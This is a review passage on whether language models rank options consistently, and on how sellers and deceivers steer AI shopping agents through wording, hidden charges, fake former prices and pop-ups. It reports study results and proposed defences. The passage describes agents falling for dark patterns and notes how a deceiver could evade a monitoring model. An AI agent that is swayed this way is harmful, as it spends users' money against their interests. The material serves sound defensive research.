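Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

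Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found high transitivity. In June 2026 they had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by average return and risk, without reasoning first. When Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third in 85.7% of cases. The other 11 models did so in 95.7% to 100% of cases. Coin flips would give 50%. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten Llama models generally satisfied transitivity, and that only the versions tuned for dialogue violated it.

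Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven downloadable models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair many times.

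Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the inconsistencies. If so, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than noise would explain. The violations remained when the researchers kept the prompt wording and option order the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

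A model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses one of these three at random for each choice: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. If a broker offered to swap its B for A, A for C and C for B in separate conversations, the model would accept all three swaps, and end up back with B, about 30% of the time. If the broker made the offers in one conversation and the model kept the same ranking throughout, it would never accept all three, because each ranking rejects one of them.

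A mixture of this kind often predicted choices better than a single ranking. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained effectively only one ranking, so something else must have caused the inconsistencies there.

These findings are compatible, partly because the tests use different standards. A model that picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 65% fails Chawla and colleagues' test, but its usual choices contain no cycle and would pass the other two. The tests also used different kinds of options. Two numbers fully describe a portfolio, so one simple rule can rank all the portfolios, but the people in the car dilemmas differ in several ways, and a model may give weight to different traits in different comparisons. Reasoning may also matter. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the expected utility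 axioms, which include transitivity, but substantially fewer when models reasoned more.

High transitivity is also weak evidence against a framing pump. Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of the options, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for order in a similar way. These corrections help measure a model's underlying preferences, but they remove some of the presentation effects that a broker would use. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models gave one position more than 95% of the probability. They consider this harmless because the portfolios are the same, but this bias would cost money if the portfolio in the favoured position carried a small extra fee. Neither experiment described the same option as both a gain and a loss.

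An agent that ranks its options consistently can still be led into a sure loss if the amounts of money it names don't agree. Suppose an agent values one hotel room at $300 and another at $260, but says the first is worth $70 more when asked to compare them directly. A broker could charge it $70 to move from the cheaper room to the better one, then buy the better room from it for $300 and sell it the cheaper one for $260. The agent would have its original room back and be $30 poorer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of question for flights, apartments and hotels. They found large disagreements between the amounts six models gave for the two kinds, even after averaging repeated answers.

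## Sellers and attackers who choose what an agent reads

The broker in a money pump writes every offer that the agent reads. In everyday use, the text an agent reads comes from its user, from sellers who follow the rules, and sometimes from people who mean to deceive.

Users control the request and can skew it by accident, for example by asking about a 40% chance of failure instead of a 60% chance of success. They have no reason to look for a way round a defence, so an effective defence should keep working.

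A seller controls the listing, including which true facts it mentions. To profit from wording, the seller needs to know which model is reading and how sensitive it is to price. For example, saying that buyers "keep" a pair of headphones swayed GPT-4o but not Llama 3.3 70B. Sellers can learn this by experiment. Buecheler and colleagues tested nine added sentences on GPT-4o, then retested the strongest, which could offset a price increase 13.3 percentage points larger than the nine did on average. The marketplace controls the order of the products. First place was worth at most 3.2% of the price with price-sensitive models, but 14% with GPT-4o-mini.

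A deceiver can also lie, hide charges or make refusing harder than agreeing. In Margolin's simulation, for example, the UBS trader lied about a shared loss, telling the agent that its own bank was losing money. A deceiver may need to know less about the model than an honest seller does, because tricks designed for people also work on agents built on several models.

### What changed in Etsy listings

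The largest study of whether sellers' text has changed since chatbots arrived is *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), which uses over six million listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. It looks for changes, intended or not, that influence AI agents without making listings noticeably worse for people.

They had GPT-5-mini read each listing's title and description and select only exceptional items. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to predict these decisions, one from the listing and the other from a blank input. The information in a listing, measured in bits, is

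log₂(p with the listing) − log₂(p without it)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to GPT-5-mini's actual decision. Frey and Ethayarajh balanced the sample so that GPT-5-mini had selected half of the listings, which makes p about 0.5 without the text. If reading the listing raises p to 0.8, the listing contains 0.68 bits. A perfectly predictable decision gives 1 bit, and a listing that misleads the predictor gives a negative number.

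Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits, 0.355 below the maximum. Later listings averaged 0.788, a rise of 0.143 bits, or 40% of the possible increase. This is roughly equivalent to p rising from 78% to 86%. The estimate comes from 19,898 listings that the researchers had kept out of training. Adjusting for price, reviews, ratings and discounts lowered the rise to 0.117 bits.

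Frey and Ethayarajh repeated the analysis on drug labels as a placebo test, since these follow official templates, and found a change of only 0.003 bits. They also had GPT-5-mini rewrite old Etsy listings without changing the facts, which added 0.018 bits. A commercial detector classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written, so AI writing explains little of the rise.

For the human comparison, 525 people each read ten older and ten newer listings. They said whether each product appealed to them and estimated how well someone could predict their answer from the listing. By this measure, the newer listings contained 0.015 fewer bits, a difference not clearly distinguishable from zero. The two results aren't fully comparable, because one comes from a trained predictor and the other from people's own estimates.

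The study supports the claim that listings became easier for a model to act on. It doesn't show that models chose them more often, since a listing that a model is certain to reject also scores highly. The sample sizes suggest that GPT-5-mini selected fewer of the newer listings than of the older ones. Balancing the two decisions reduced 500,000 listings from each period to about 154,000 older and 45,000 newer listings. This implies that the rarer decision, presumably selection, fell from about 15% of listings to under 5%. Etsy may have gained many ordinary products that are easy to reject, which would raise the score without any seller writing for machines. The drug labels can't rule this out, because they contain no information about which products Etsy sellers offer.

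There is even less evidence of framing. GPT-5-mini's rewording of the old listings produced only about an eighth of the rise, so most of the rise probably came from different facts or products. A seller who tested wordings on a model might achieve more.

The timing only partly fits the idea that sellers were adapting. *The Quiet Rewrite*, published by Chicago Booth at Frey and Ethayarajh's university, describes a market that adapted twice. Compared with mid-2022, information was 0.110 bits higher in early 2023, 0.054 higher in early 2024 and 0.120 higher in early 2025. The last increase followed the launch of ChatGPT Search, which could read live listings. The first came when ChatGPT couldn't read them, so sellers had less to gain from writing for it. Frey and Ethayarajh say their data can't establish what caused the rise or what sellers intended.

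Among newer listings that a model would select, each additional bit was associated with 15.5% more reviews after adjusting for the seller and the listing's age. Reviews are a rough measure of sales. The study doesn't measure whether buyers overpaid or regretted a purchase, so it doesn't show that they were harmed. A clearer listing may have helped them.

### Pages designed to deceive

Deceptive page designs, often called dark patterns, provide more direct evidence of harm. For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026, first released in October 2025), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built a mock shop, news site, music service and health portal with 14 such designs. One added a warranty to the shopping cart without notice. Another offered a paid membership in a pop-up and hid the option to refuse behind a "more options" button.

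Six agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted 88 combinations of a task and a single deceptive design, three times each. The agents fell for the design in 41% of runs. Skyvern and BrowserUse did so in 72% and 69%, compared with 15% for WebArena and 12% for Agent-E. However, the agents with low rates often got stuck or failed before they reached the deceptive design. Each of the six finished the task and avoided the design in only 13% to 22% of runs, so a low rate mostly reflected weakness at the task.

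The 41% doesn't measure framing, because only two of the 14 designs worded a refusal as giving something up ("I don't want benefits" and "I don't want faster web"), and one of those also hid the refusal. Half of the 14 hid an option or selected one in advance, and none used a false former price. The published rates combine designs into broad, overlapping categories, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of wording.

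In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) separated the types more clearly. They inserted deceptive designs into 55 real websites and tested five agents and 29 people. The table shows how often each group fell for some of the designs.

| Design | People (%) | Agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that shames the user for refusing | 15 | 3–17 |
| Fake popularity | 9 | 6–7 |
| Confusing wording, such as double negatives | 53 | 48–66 |
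| Option selected in advance | 56 | 63–87 |
| Hidden information | 82 | 85–92 |

Hiding information and preselecting options worked much better than emotional wording, on people as well as agents. The figures for hidden information may be too high, because they count anyone who never opened the hidden text, even if the task didn't require opening it.

Fake popularity had a much larger effect in *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), where agents fell for designs based on popularity or testimonials in 60% to 94% of attempts, compared with 18% for people. One likely reason for the difference is that these claims could bear on the product the agent had to choose, while the claim in the example that Guo and colleagues print promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for. The recommendation tests in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) also placed popularity claims where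 they could affect the choice, and claims of 50,000 sales reduced accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5%.

Cuvin and colleagues also give a rare example of a suspicious reference price. Two air fryers each cost $882.90, but the page said one of them had been reduced from $1,669.99. The agent chose that one, reasoning that it was better in "value or original quality". In this reasoning, the old price is both a reference point for judging value and evidence about the product's quality. This was one attempt, so it doesn't show how often a former price changes a purchase.

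### Defences against someone who adapts

Restating every option in a neutral form protects well against unintended effects of wording, as probability canonicalization did for advice. A seller can get around this by withholding a number that the restatement needs. "Most buyers keep it" can't be converted into a return rate the way "nine out of ten buyers keep it" can. The seller can also mention only flattering facts, and a faithful restatement will still contain only those facts. A stronger version would ignore the seller's prose and take prices, past prices and return rates from the marketplace's records. It would expose an invented former price, but it would fail if the marketplace's operator were the one deceiving the agent.

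Showing both frames has similar limits. *DeFrame* (2026) has a model rewrite a prompt in the opposite framing, derive guidelines and revise its first answer. Its tests concerned fairness, not purchases. In shopping, the model would have to notice that a description is one-sided and know what the other side is. That is easy for a success rate, whose opposite is a failure rate, but a best-seller badge or crossed-out price has no obvious opposite.

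Reasoning before choosing helps most when the agent can calculate the right answer, but an adaptive seller can give it something else to reason about. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tests, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought it.

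Across the whole test, raising the limit increased the share of attempts in which Gemini fell for a trick from 37.6% to 71.2%. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes agents more vulnerable. But task completion also rose, from 16.4% to 26.9%. At the lower limit, at least 46% of attempts ended with neither outcome, so the agent may often have stopped before the trick could work. If few attempts had both outcomes, then among attempts with at least one, the share that fell for the trick barely changed, from 70% to 73%. More reasoning didn't change how vulnerable OpenAI's o3 was. These results are evidence that longer reasoning doesn't protect agents, but only weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

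Specific warnings work better than general ones, but they are easier to evade. Ersoy and colleagues found that instructions naming the trick and explaining how to avoid it cut the rate at which agents fell for it by about 32%, to 43%. The test was small, with two tasks. One instruction was to remove the warranty from the cart, which a seller could defeat by adding a different charge. Takenami and colleagues likewise gave the warned buyers several countermeasures in the Craigslist negotiations. General prompts to be rational helped little in the earlier experiments.

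A second model can look for tricks that the user hasn't named. When Cuvin and colleagues had one inspect each page and warn the agent, the average completion rate rose from 23.4% to 58.3%. The rate was 42.6% when they gave the agent only definitions and examples. The second model helped most with obvious pressure, such as countdowns. It did worse than the definitions and examples alone against misleading wording and layout, so a deceiver could adapt by using these subtler tricks.

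Developers can also test an agent by giving the "keep" description to one product and the "return" description to the other, then swapping the descriptions to see whether the choice follows the wording. They would need to swap the order of the products separately. A test before release covers only the wordings the developer thought of, and a seller can keep searching for others. Buecheler and colleagues found that 12 truthful rewrites of one product description offset between 2.3% and 8.0% of the price with GPT-4o.

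Running the swap on the actual offer just before an expensive purchase would be harder to evade, but it would require at least one extra model call. If the agent's choice changed, the software could decide by price and verified ratings or ask the user. The check would not catch a false claim that stays in every rewording.

These changes in wording don't remove a warranty that the page has already put in the cart. Ersoy and colleagues detected this trick by checking the agent's recorded actions to see whether the warranty was still in the cart at checkout. A shopping program could make a similar check before paying, by comparing the items and the total with what the user requested. This check doesn't depend on the model noticing the trick, so a seller can't defeat it just by changing the wording. It also needs to cover subscriptions and data sharing, which may not appear in the total.

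Asking a person to approve each step is a less reliable substitute. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that supervising an agent increased people's mental workload and could narrow their attention, so they may miss the same trick the agent does.
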